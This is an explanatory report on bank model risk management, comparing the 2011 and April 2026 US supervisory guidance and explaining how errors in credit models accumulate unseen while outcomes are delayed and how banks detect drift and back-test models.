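# Bank model risk management and the hidden build-up of errors in decisions that depend on AI

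## What is model risk, and how can errors build up unseen?

Model risk is the chance of harm from decisions based on a wrong model, or on a sound model used wrongly. The term comes from banking, where firms use models to help decide who gets a loan, what a security is worth and how much capital to hold against losses. Model risk management (MRM) consists of the rules, staff and tests a bank uses to try to limit that risk.

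A model, in this sense, is a method that uses theory, usually statistical, to turn input data into estimates. The definition that stood for fifteen years comes from *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Under that definition, a model has an input part that takes in data and assumptions, a processing part that turns them into estimates, and a reporting part that puts the estimates into a form managers can use. A credit scoring model, for example, takes in an applicant's income, debts and payment history and returns the probability of default, or failure to repay. The inputs may be qualitative, even one person's judgement, as long as the output is a number.

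In April 2026 the agencies replaced that text. The definition in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* of that month is narrower. It requires the method to be "complex", and it excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them.

### A wrong model and a misused one

In 2011, supervisors traced model risk mainly to errors in a model and the misuse of a sound model. Suppose the developers of a tool for valuing houses recorded some floor areas in square feet and others in square metres. The valuations would be unreliable however carefully the bank used them, because the error is in the data. Now suppose the data are clean and the tool values suburban family houses very well, but a loan officer uses it on a farm. It would still return a figure to the nearest dollar, but that figure would be a poor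 guide to the farm's value.

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the letter that accompanied the joint text, also counts misunderstanding a model's limits and assumptions as a source of model risk, alongside misuse. In *Model Validation* (2000), a bulletin to national banks, OCC staff had already noted that decision makers often mistook a model's risk estimate for the worst case, although the bank could plausibly lose more.

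A bank may misuse a model by knowingly applying an old one to a new product, or it may do so unintentionally as markets or customers change while the model stays the same. Such a change is usually called drift when it alters the inputs, or how they relate to outcomes, and makes the model less accurate. For example, a lender might begin to receive applications from self-employed people, whom it rarely saw before. This change in the inputs is visible in the application forms. Alternatively, applicants might look the same on paper but default more often than earlier applicants with the same income and payment history, perhaps because rents have risen. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) showed that monitors that look only at inputs and scores cannot detect this second kind of drift.

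Borrowers sometimes cause drift on purpose. In *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Kenya, a data scientist at a large bank described customers who had worked out that a busy account earned a higher credit limit. The bank responded by adding other features to the model, which restricted how much activity alone could raise the limit. Another lender in the study, with at least 15 models, updated them less regularly and trusted its basic assumptions about borrowers' psychology.

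Validation tests whether a model works as intended and where it stops working, both before and during use. Before a bank uses the model to make loans, reviewers can read the code, question the theory and check the data. The most direct test, though, is to compare the model's estimates with what later happened, which reviewers can't do until the outcomes are known.

### Waiting for the outcome

A model works without feedback until the true outcomes are known, and that wait varies widely by field. For card fraud it may be only several days, the time customers take to react, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026); for insurance claims it runs from months to years. Solozobov gives 30 to 180 days for fraud, counting until a dispute or investigation produces an answer, and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit, where the loan has to run its course.

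*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested how delays in learning outcomes affect an alarm for declining performance, using a model that predicted whether people would seek mental-health treatment. The model's precision, meaning the share of its positive predictions that were right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and no monitor that worked without outcomes gave a reliable signal. An alarm set to go off when precision dropped by more than 5% did so soon after the decline began if outcomes arrived at once. It lagged with a week's delay, and with delays of months to years, which are realistic in that field, it never went off before the simulation ended. The drift was artificial and the field is not lending, but a lender would also have to wait for outcomes before such an alarm could go off.

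A latent error is one that has entered decisions but has not yet caused visible harm. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide (or Bias) the Understanding and Analysis of Risks* describes James Reason's distinction, in accident research, between the active failures of frontline workers and latent failures, such as a poor management decision or a flawed design. *Causal factors and configuration paths for chemical occupational accidents*, which draws on 154 cases in China, describes latent conditions as having a time lag and accumulating. In lending, both the time lag and the accumulation can be quantified.

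### Twelve months of loans

Suppose a lender grants 1,000 loans on the first day of every month. Its model predicts that 2% of the borrowers will default within a year, but the true rate is 3%. The lender therefore expects 20 defaults from each monthly group and will get about 30.

The lender doesn't have the full result for the January group until the end of December. By then it has made 12,000 loans across twelve groups, all based on the same estimate. It has planned for 240 defaults, but about 360 of these loans will default. If each of the roughly 120 extra defaults costs $5,000, the lender's prices and reserves are about $600,000 short.

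The table follows the build-up, on the simplifying assumption that each group's defaults spread evenly over its twelve months.

| End of month | Loans on the books | Defaults the model predicts | Defaults that will occur | Unpredicted defaults built in | Unpredicted defaults so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 60 | 90 | 30 | 5 |
| 6 | 6,000 | 120 | 180 | 60 | 18 |
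| 12 | 12,000 | 240 | 360 | 120 | 65 |

By mid-year the lender has made loans that will lead to 60 unpredicted defaults. It has seen about 18 of them, mixed in with 35 that it expected. In practice it would probably see fewer, because lenders commonly count a loan as defaulted only after about ninety days of missed payments. Withdrawing the model on 31 December also does little to help. It protects next year's borrowers, but 55 of the 120 unpredicted defaults on loans already made have yet to happen.

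A full count of defaults takes twelve months, but an attentive lender can spot a problem sooner. Defaults 50% above forecast by mid-year are a fair hint that the model is wrong, and in 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC asked for "early warning" measures on models with long horizons. A less attentive lender can take longer than twelve months, because a high count may be due to luck. Even if the model's 2% prediction were exactly right, a group of 1,000 borrowers would have 30 or more defaults about one time in fifty, assuming they default independently of one another. A manager who likes the model therefore has an excuse to wait for February's figures, and then for March's, while each month of waiting adds another ten unpredicted defaults.

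The supervisors gave the example of a bank that changes its underwriting, the standards by which it decides who qualifies for credit, while its credit risk models lag behind. Costly decisions can then build up before anyone sees the model's performance fall. The supervisors added that users may believe model risk is low simply because results look good, as they often do for a while in lending.

### Error, decisions, time

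The 120 is the size of the error multiplied by the number of decisions that depend on it and by the time until someone notices it.

unpredicted defaults = 0.01 × 1,000 loans a month × 12 months = 120

Halving any one of these factors halves the harm. But they are not independent, because a small error tends to last longer. Suppose a bigger lender makes 10,000 loans a month, with a predicted default rate of 2% and a true rate of 2.1%. Its loans from one year will also produce 120 unpredicted defaults. But the lender needs about 80,000 completed loans to distinguish so small a gap from chance at two standard deviations. That takes eight monthly groups of loans, and the eighth is complete only at the end of month nineteen. By then, the lender has made loans that will produce 190 unpredicted defaults.

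Drift delays detection further. Suppose the first lender's error grew in even steps, from almost nothing in January to a full percentage point in December. The year would leave about 65 unpredicted defaults on the books. That is fewer than a constant one-point error would leave, but at the end of the year the lender could fully judge only the January group, for which the model would look almost exactly right.

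How soon anyone notices an error also depends on what they check. A model can rank applicants correctly by risk while all its probabilities are too low, and a lender that checks only the ranking will find nothing wrong. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) notes that, for credit scores in general, the ranking can look intact while the lender misprices the risk. In the loan example, the riskier applicants may well default more often than the safer ones, as the model predicts, even though total defaults are 50% higher than predicted.

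Some errors never come to light. A lender that wrongly turns away good borrowers does not find out whether they would have repaid, because it never lent to them. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) rightly treats this as a separate problem from delay, since waiting longer will not produce the missing outcome. As a remedy, it considers seeking outcomes for a random or deliberately chosen subset of cases. For a lender, that could mean granting some loans the model would refuse, which costs money.

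### Why banks came early to this

Banks relied on models early and, unlike most users of models, had government examiners who could ask how the models worked. A retailer with a bad sales forecast mostly loses its own money, while a failing bank can also cost depositors and taxpayers theirs. The OCC had examination guidance on credit-scoring models by 1997. Its bulletin of 2000 drew on cases it had observed in which banks seriously damaged their profits and reputations by relying on erroneous estimates or reading too much into a model's results. In many more cases, the OCC added, only luck had prevented large losses. In material for a workshop in 2006, the OCC observed that using scoring models for portfolio risk and regulatory capital raised the level of model risk. That seems right, since a wrong model could now leave a bank with too little capital to absorb the losses from its models' errors.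 In the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, losses on US mortgages far exceeded what many models had implied. The guidance of 2011 extended the earlier concern with validation to the whole life of a model. "Model risk should be treated like other risks," said Mark Levonian, a senior OCC official, in the OCC's news release (2011). The guidance cites only "supervisory and industry experience over the past several years" and never names the crisis, so the connection between them is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

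### When the output is text

The models discussed so far produce numbers. NIST, the US standards institute, defines generative AI as models that imitate the structure of their input data to make new content, such as text, images or audio. The kind that matters most in offices is the large language model (LLM). Harvard's Belfer Center describes an LLM as a model trained on large bodies of text to interpret and generate text, typically by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

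Generative AI that writes a page of prose about a loan applicant does not produce a quantitative estimate, so it fits the 2011 definition of a model poorly. The agencies avoided this problem in 2026 by leaving generative AI out of the new guidance, along with AI agents, which are generative systems that take actions through software tools. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, calls both "novel and rapidly evolving", but banks are using them anyway. In November 2026 the OCC issued a separate framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the US government's official term for AI since that autumn and does not imply any particular level of ability. The OCC (2026) expects examiners to find AI in credit decisions, payments and fraud detection, among other uses.

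Such uses often form a decision chain, a series of steps in which each uses the output of the one before and the last commits the organisation. These chains are not new. The OCC pointed out in 2000 that the assumptions in one model, such as the rate at which borrowers pay off their mortgages early, generally come from another model, which needs its own validation. A bank can at least check numerical assumptions like this one, by comparing the early repayments it assumed with the actual ones each month.

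An LLM might condense an applicant's bank statements and letters into one page, and a second LLM might write a risk note from that page, which a credit officer reads before approving the loan. If the summary left out a second mortgage, the note would still match the summary and read well, so the officer would have no reason to go back to the statements. The harm depends on the same three quantities, but the bank would struggle to measure them. The size of an omission can't be expressed in percentage points, and there is no set date when the bank would find out that the summary was wrong. If the borrower defaults two years later, the loss will look like any other bad loan. Detecting degradation and drift is difficult in general, and in a March 2026 report NIST still listed it among the barriers to monitoring AI systems in use.

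Bank rules on model risk developed around estimates that could later be checked against actual outcomes. It is unclear how much these rules help when a model writes text that later steps rely on before anyone has checked it.

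## What do bank supervisors ask banks to do about model risk?

US supervisors set out detailed expectations in 2011 and replaced them with much shorter ones in April 2026. Large banks built their model departments around the 2011 guidance, and the new text is hard to follow without knowing what the agencies cut from it.

Bankers usually call the 2011 guidance SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The OCC issued the same text as Bulletin 2011-12. Before the guidance took hold, many banks left model risk to a handful of validators, who sometimes approved a model without asking what the bank would use it for, according to *US model risk rules put lions back in their cages* in the trade publication Risk.net.

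### A model's path through the 2011 system

Under the 2011 guidance, developers building a model for a bank's card division to predict which customers would default, for example, first had to state the model's purpose. They then had to show that their data suited that purpose, compare their method with alternatives, and test extreme inputs to find where the model stopped working. They had to document all this clearly enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to follow. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned that people who know a model well may see little value in documenting it, and told banks to give those people a reason to document it properly.

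The model also got an entry in the bank's inventory, its register of models. Each division could keep its own list, but someone had to keep one for the whole firm, and it had to include models still in development or recently retired. An entry listed the model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, its inputs (which might be other models), the people responsible, and the dates of past and planned validations. It also stated how long the bank expected the model to remain valid. That estimate may have been the most useful item for a model that gets worse slowly, because someone had to work out when the model would go out of date.

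Validation had three parts. In the first, reviewers assessed conceptual soundness, or whether the model's design, assumptions and data made sense for its purpose. For example, they might raise an applicant's income by 1% and check that the predicted chance of default barely changed. A jump from 2% to 6% would suggest that the model was unstable. If reviewers found serious flaws, the bank was supposed to keep the model out of use, or tightly restrict its use, until the developers fixed them.

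The second part, ongoing monitoring, began once the model was in use. Staff checked that the incoming data were still accurate and that nobody had changed the code without approval. They compared the model's estimates with a benchmark, such as a vendor's model or data from a credit bureau. They also studied overrides, cases in which a person had rejected or changed the model's output, because frequent or consistently successful overrides often mean the model needs revision.

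Outcomes analysis, the third part, compared the model's outputs with what later happened. One form is back-testing, which uses results from a period the developers did not use to build the model. For models with long horizons, the Federal Reserve and OCC also wanted banks to begin "early warning" measures very shortly after introducing the model. A card division might, for example, count new customers who missed one of their first three payments. Banks still had to back-test these models over the full period.

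Banks also had to review every model at least once a year. Reviewers had to decide whether the model was working as intended and whether the existing validation was sufficient, and they could affirm the earlier work without repeating it. Supervisors called a full validation at "some fixed interval" good practice but didn't specify the interval. The OCC (2025), in a clarification for small banks, noted that some had taken it to be a year.

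Yearly reviews could limit how far an error builds up. The lender described earlier built in ten unpredicted defaults a month. If the error began just after one review, the lender would have built in 120 by the next, or 240 if reviews were two years apart. But a review only stops the build-up if the reviewers can see the error. So few loans would be completed after a year that reviewers would need the early-warning measures to make a strong case that the model was wrong.

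### Who could stop a model

The business unit that used a model generally owned it and was accountable for its use and performance. Separate control staff had the authority to restrict a model's use. They could also temporarily exempt a model from the usual validation, but only with safeguards such as a deadline for completing it.

Banks could also allow for a model's uncertainty by making its estimates more cautious. The supervisors accepted this with some suspicion, because planning for an extreme loss within the model's estimated range of losses is not cautious if that range is wrong, and a bank can use the added caution as an excuse not to repair the model.

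The board of directors had final responsibility for model risk. The board or its delegates approved the bank's policies on model risk and reviewed them every year. Senior managers reported to the board on significant risks, both from individual models and from all models together. Internal auditors checked whether the inventory was complete, whether validations happened on time and whether the validators had the skill and standing to do their job. Auditors who had helped validate models could not help assess the overall framework.

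A bank remained responsible for any model it bought from a vendor. It had to ask the vendor for evidence of how the model was developed and tested, and compare the model's performance with the bank's own outcomes. If the vendor kept the code secret, the bank could rely more on benchmarks and on varying the inputs. It also needed a plan in case the vendor withdrew the product or went out of business.

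### Effective challenge

A bank could follow all these procedures on schedule and still keep a bad model. The "guiding principle" of the 2011 guidance was therefore effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get it changed. The Federal Reserve and OCC said effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

Reviewers have the right incentives if they gain nothing from a model's approval. Separating them from the developers helps, and so does paying them for the quality of their criticism. Competence includes knowledge of the business as well as mathematics. A good statistician who knows little about card lending might approve a method without realising that the bank had just begun to accept customers it used to refuse. Influence comes from formal authority, rank and the support of senior managers. The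 supervisors suggested looking for cases in which validation had led a bank to change a model or how it used one. If a validation team's reports never lead to changes, the models may be excellent, but it is more likely that the team lacks influence.

The supervisors welcomed questions from the people who use a model every day, but explained why a bank should not depend on those users to challenge it. Users may not bother to object if the model hardly affects their results or if changing it is expensive. They tend to look only at the parts that affect their own measured performance or pay, and they are less likely to dispute an error that favours them. In the loan example, a default rate that is too low makes every loan look more profitable, which lets the sales staff approve more loans and earn larger bonuses.

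### What the agencies changed in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance, which the FDIC had adopted in 2017. The Federal Reserve calls the new guidance SR 26-2, and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC also withdrew its handbook booklet on model risk and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

The 2026 guidance is less than a third as long as the 2011 guidance and much less directive in tone. In 2011 the supervisors told banks what they "should" do on almost every page. In 2026 the Federal Reserve and OCC used the word once, in a footnote about generative AI and other tools that the guidance does not cover. Elsewhere they described what "sound practice" involves.

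The narrower definition of a model leaves out simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules, and it drops the "mathematical" theories that the 2011 text included. A rule that declines anyone with two missed payments in the past year would now normally fall outside it, but a complex statistical forecast would still count as a model, even if built in a spreadsheet. In 2011 the supervisors called spreadsheets and other tools that users build themselves "particularly prone to model risk". A wrong formula in a simple spreadsheet can still misprice a loan, but catching it now falls to the bank's general controls. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) advises banks to reassess their inventories, since the new definition may remove tools that previously needed full treatment as models.

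The agencies also defined model risk more narrowly, as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". The 2011 definition covered adverse consequences of any kind, including damage to a bank's reputation.

The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, the Federal Reserve and OCC set no minimum size in 2011, while the FDIC used $1 billion when it adopted the guidance. The new figure appears to match the size below which the OCC treats a bank as a community bank. A smaller bank may still find the guidance relevant if it has many complex models or goes beyond traditional community banking.

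In 2011, the supervisors called materiality important but gave banks no way to assess it, as Sullivan & Cromwell noted. They now base it on exposure, meaning how much the bank's decisions rely on the model's output, and on purpose, such as meeting a regulatory requirement. A bank weighs materiality together with the model's inherent risk, which depends on factors such as its complexity, assumptions and data. If the bank judges a model immaterial, it may need only to record it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

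This is an improvement for a validation team with hundreds of models and too few people. It also accounts for two of the three quantities that determine a hidden loss, because exposure reflects the number of decisions and inherent risk bears on the likely size of the error. The agencies did not list the third, the time an error takes to show, but a bank could reasonably count slow outcomes as one of the "data constraints" that raise inherent risk.

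The guidance still calls for effective challenge, which now depends on expertise, independence and organisational standing. The agencies added that the quality of validation depends on its rigour "rather than on organizational structure". Orrick called this a notable shift, though it may be smaller than it looks, because the supervisors had already written in 2011 that independence was not an end in itself and that they would judge it by actions and outcomes. The guidance no longer includes the practical advice on securing independence, including pay tied to critical review and explicit authority to challenge developers. One practitioner, quoted in ProSight's *How SR 26-2 Changes the Model Risk Playbook*, concluded that banks can defend using outside validators if those validators have the expertise and authority to challenge a model's owners.

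The agencies said plainly that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The 2011 guidance was not formally binding either. But as Sullivan & Cromwell pointed out, it referred to "supervisory expectations", and this left banks unsure how examiners would treat a departure from it. In a footnote, the agencies kept the power to act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore can't fault a bank merely for skipping a yearly review, but could do so if neglected models made the bank unsafe. If a model's errors build up slowly, the bank may have made most of the resulting bad loans before anyone could show that it was unsafe.

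### Safeguards against slow decline

The agencies cut or shortened most of the provisions that would have helped a bank to notice a gradual decline.

| Safeguard | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic review | Every model, at least once a year | Timing varies with the model and its use |
| Early-warning measures | From very shortly after introduction, for long-horizon models | No mention |
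| Overrides | Examine the reasons and track the results | No mention |
| Challenge from users | Useful, but often weak and self-interested | Useful, with no warning |
| Favourable economic conditions | Validation matters because estimates can become too optimistic | No mention |
| Results persistently outside the acceptable range | Correct or redevelop the model | Correction or redevelopment may be warranted |
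| Model inventory | Detailed entries, including how long the model should remain valid | Enough information to understand the risks |
| Limits on use | Control staff have authority to restrict models | One possible control when a model is in use before validation is complete |
| Board of directors | Approves policies and reviews them yearly | No mention |

The 2026 guidance kept the core of the earlier system. The Federal Reserve and OCC still described conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring as the parts of validation, and still wanted banks to watch for changes in customers, products and markets. They also made a useful addition, out-of-time testing, in which developers try a model on data from a different period than the data used to build it. A conscientious bank could follow the new guidance and still do everything it did before.

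A less conscientious bank no longer has deadlines for reviewing its models. People will notice a model that fails suddenly, but they may not notice one that gets slightly worse every month, and a yearly review at least obliged someone to look. The loss of the early-warning measures is probably more serious, because a yearly review could be a formality, whereas a rising count of missed first payments gives a reviewer evidence to challenge a model. The agencies have also dropped their warning about users, which makes this worse, and now present users' feedback only as a source of insight. A bank that relied on its sales staff to report an over-optimistic credit model might not learn of the problem for a long time.

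### Why the agencies did it, and who objected

In its covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve attributed the revision to fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback, and to advances in modelling. The OCC (2026) put more emphasis on proportionality in its news release, describing the change as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and match supervision to each bank's risks.

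Decent evidence supports the complaint about burden. In 2025 the OCC found that community banks were treating the guidance as a set of prescriptive requirements, including a full validation of models every year, which the supervisors had never asked for. Some Republicans in Congress also objected that examiners had applied the guidance to tools that were not models. They also had a legal argument. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded that the guidance counted as a rule under the law that requires agencies to submit their rules to Congress, but the agencies had never submitted it.

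In April 2025, the Bank Policy Institute, a trade association for large banks, called for the repeal of SR 11-7. Senior model risk executives at US banks disagreed and wanted consistent supervision and audit of models, Risk.net reported in *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’*. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since banks pay for validation and model risk executives owe part of their authority to the rules. But the executives also knew better than most what their banks might stop doing without the guidance.

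The replacement seems to have surprised people who had followed the dispute for a year. "Right now, everybody is in a state of mass confusion," one model risk executive told Risk.net for *Hopes, fears and ‘mass confusion’*, which also reported that banks were pleased that they could put their most important reviews first. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consultancy Charles River Associates (CRA), described a similarly mixed reaction. Practitioners liked the greater emphasis on materiality but worried about models bought from vendors and about the exclusion of generative AI. The OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for generative AI that November.

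Experts disagree on whether the treatment of vendors became stricter. CRA wrote that the agencies had raised the standard for understanding a vendor's model, while Sullivan & Cromwell saw "a lighter touch". Both readings have some support, but on balance the agencies now ask for less. They now say a bank should understand the conceptual soundness of a vendor's model, but they no longer list the evidence it should demand or mention a contingency plan for losing the vendor.

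In March 2026, a few weeks before the new guidance, *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* (Xiao, 2026) reported that risk managers had warned that the US was replacing government supervisors with internal auditors, who work for the banks, and that this could compromise the auditors' independence. In the new guidance, the agencies replaced the auditors' list of tasks with a general duty to evaluate whether model risk management is rigorous and effective. A strong audit department can do a lot with that duty, but a weak one has fewer specific requirements to cite when a manager asks why it needs the override records.

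It is too early to tell who was right, because the new guidance is less than eight months old. A lender that began reviewing its models less often in May 2026 wouldn't yet know what it had missed.

### Britain and Canada

Other countries have kept more of the older approach. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's bank supervisor, published its principles in May 2023 as Supervisory Statement SS1/23, and they took effect a year later. They apply to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital, so coverage depends on how a bank uses models rather than on a figure like $30 billion. The regulator expects banks to have models independently validated and to make a named senior manager accountable for model risk. Its definition of a model is wider than the new American one because it still includes mathematical theories and allows qualitative outputs.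 It also asks banks to consider similar controls for complex fixed rules outside the definition if important decisions depend on them.

Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline covers insurers as well as banks. Like the American agencies, the Canadian supervisor wants tighter controls on riskier models, but it did not limit the guideline to large institutions. In July 2026, CRA described international approaches as increasingly divergent. An international bank may therefore drop a set of lending rules from its American model inventory while its London office still has to consider whether to validate them.

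## How do banks detect a model that is getting worse?

Banks have two main ways to check a model already in use. Staff can compare today's applicants with the people whose data the developers used to build the model, or they can compare the model's forecasts with what later happened. In slides for a workshop, the OCC (2006) called these front-end and back-end analysis. Staff can do front-end analysis immediately, but it gives only indirect evidence of whether the model still works. Back-end analysis gives direct evidence, but a lender may have to wait a year or more for the outcomes.

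As reasons why a credit model may fail, the OCC's slides gave the two kinds of drift described earlier, in the applicants themselves and in how their characteristics relate to default. Suppose the lender from the earlier loan example sorts its applicants into three bands. When the developers built the model, 50% of applicants were in the low-risk band, where 1% defaulted, 30% were in the middle band, where 2% did, and 20% were in the high-risk band, where 4.5% did. The overall default rate is the average of these rates, weighted by the shares:

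0.50 × 1% + 0.30 × 2% + 0.20 × 4.5% = 2%

If customers shift toward the riskier bands, so that the shares become 40%, 30% and 30%, the default rate rises to 2.35%. The model still predicts the default rate in each band correctly, so its overall forecast also rises to 2.35%.

Now suppose the share of applicants in each band stays the same, but the default rate in every band rises by half. The overall default rate rises to 3%, while the model still forecasts 2%. Researchers write the mix of applicants as P(X) and the chance of an outcome for a given kind of applicant as P(Y | X). The bank can see only a change in P(X) before borrowers stop paying.

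### Measuring a change in the applicants

The most common front-end measure is the population stability index (PSI). For each band, staff subtract the old share from the new one and multiply the result by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old. They then add up the bands:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

The two numbers multiplied for each band are both positive if the band grew and both negative if it shrank. Their product is positive either way, so the changes can't cancel out when the products are added. For the shift in the example, the sum is about 0.06.

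| Band | Old share | New share | Difference | ln(new ÷ old) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High risk | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | | | | | 0.063 |

As a rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 means no substantial change, 0.10 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. The lender would therefore get no warning, even though its riskiest band has grown by half. If that band doubled to 40% of applicants and the safest band shrank by the same 20 percentage points, the PSI would be 0.24, which still counts as a small change.

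Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* that these thresholds have little statistical basis. The same PSI can be strong evidence of a change in a large sample but noise in a small one, and using more bands adds noise. With 1,000 applicants in three bands, chance alone would almost never produce a PSI as high as 0.06. But a lender that sorted 100 applicants into ten equal bands would get a PSI above 0.10 more than a third of the time, even if nothing had changed.

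Ordinary significance tests, by contrast, can flag changes too small to matter when the sample is large. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable, though few bankers would care about the difference.

One alternative in their review uses the largest relative change in any band, which is 50% in the loan example. This measure would have caught the growth of the riskiest band. The bank sets its own limit, and can make it stricter for models on which more money depends. But tiny bands exceed the limit easily, since growing from 1% of applicants to 1.5% is also a 50% increase.

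Any of these measures can miss slow drift if the bank keeps updating the data it compares against. If the shift in the example took a year, and staff compared each month's applicants only with the previous month's, every monthly PSI would be below 0.001. Staff need to compare new applicants with the development data instead.

Staff also need to check each applicant characteristic separately, because changes in two of them can offset each other. For example, if applicants' incomes and existing debts both fall, the average predicted default rate could stay the same even though the applicants are now quite different and the model may work less well for them.

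### A change in the customers or in the data

A bank can't tell from an alarm about a model's inputs what has changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit for a marketing campaign, every customer gains an enquiry. Many will look riskier, although their finances haven't changed. Retraining the model would be the wrong response, at least until someone had worked out what an enquiry now indicates about risk.

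In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested how much this confusion matters, using a model that predicted which users of a music streaming service would cancel. They simulated a real fall in activity by including more people who seldom used the service. They also simulated a data fault by setting recorded activity to zero for a random half of users, as if a link between two databases had failed.

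They then tried two methods that estimate a model's performance without new outcomes. Importance weighting assumes that the population has changed, so it gives more weight to past cases that resemble current ones. On a performance scale from 0 to 1, its estimate was off by 0.01 when activity had really fallen and by 0.16 when the data were faulty. Optimal transport assumes that only the way the data are recorded has changed, so it matches new cases to old ones. Its estimate was off by 0.05 for the faulty data and by 0.41 for the real fall in activity. When both problems occurred together, assuming that performance had not changed would have been more accurate than using either method.

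One remedy is to monitor the data systems themselves, so that staff know which step failed and can reproduce the fault on older cases with known outcomes. This generally improved the estimates. It also helps a bank decide what to repair first, because a dramatic fault in an unimportant input may do less harm than a short delay in an important one.

### Estimating performance without outcomes

Monitors based on inputs can raise too many alarms as well as too few. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that tests on individual inputs do not measure how well the model performs. They can therefore raise alarms when the model is working well, and staff who have investigated several false alarms may start to ignore them.

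A more direct approach estimates a model's accuracy from its own probabilities. If a model gives 1,000 borrowers an average default probability of 2%, the calculation uses about 20 defaults. This assumes that the probabilities are still correct, which is what the bank wants to check. If the true default rate has risen to 3%, the calculation still uses 20 defaults instead of 30. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* makes the same criticism of a popular open-source tool, whose estimates are typically too favourable when the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed.

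That paper also tested a combination of monitors on about 590,000 card transactions, with artificial drift and simulated waits of 30 to 180 days for outcomes. The monitors detected the drift in every test where the inputs changed, but never when only the relation between inputs and fraud changed. This second kind of drift is likely because criminals try to make their transactions look normal.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a method intended to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. It generates many slightly different versions of a model, all plausible given its training data. These versions should agree where the training data determine the answer and differ where the model is close to guessing. The method measures how far the most divergent version departs from the original on familiar cases, then on new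 ones. It raises an alarm if the gap on new cases is larger than almost all the gaps on familiar ones.

The method gave few false alarms when Nguyen and colleagues tested it on data about heart disease and hospital deaths, and on medical and everyday images. They suggest it could also suit insurance and finance. But it too relies on inputs, so it misses the same problems.

Another option is to obtain outcomes for a few well-chosen cases. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) combines this with estimates of performance under gradual change. Its real-world test used school yearbook portraits from several decades, which a person can label in seconds. A lender can't get outcomes for recent loans that quickly, because nobody can say for certain whether a loan made last month will default. These methods can find some kinds of problems early,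 but a lender still needs outcomes to rule out the rest.

### Back-testing a trading model

Outcomes arrive much faster on a trading desk, which knows its profit or loss every evening. Banks estimate potential trading losses with a measure called value-at-risk (VaR). A one-day 99% VaR of $10 million means that the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on only one day in a hundred. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. In a trading year of about 250 days, an accurate model should produce two or three exceptions.

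The Basle Committee (now spelled Basel) is an international group of bank supervisors. Its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sorts models into three zones by the number of exceptions in 250 days: green for four or fewer, yellow for five to nine, and red for ten or more. The committee based these zones on probabilities that assume each day is independent of the others.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Chance if true coverage is 99% | Chance if it is 98% | Chance if it is 97% |
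|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

A correct model therefore has five or more exceptions, which puts it outside the green zone, about 11% of the time. A model that covers only 98% of days has twice as many exceptions as it should, but it stays in the green zone about 44% of the time. If ten out of 100 banks had a 98% model and the rest had accurate ones, then after a year about ten of the accurate models and five or six of the bad ones would be outside the green zone, while the other four or five bad models would have passed.

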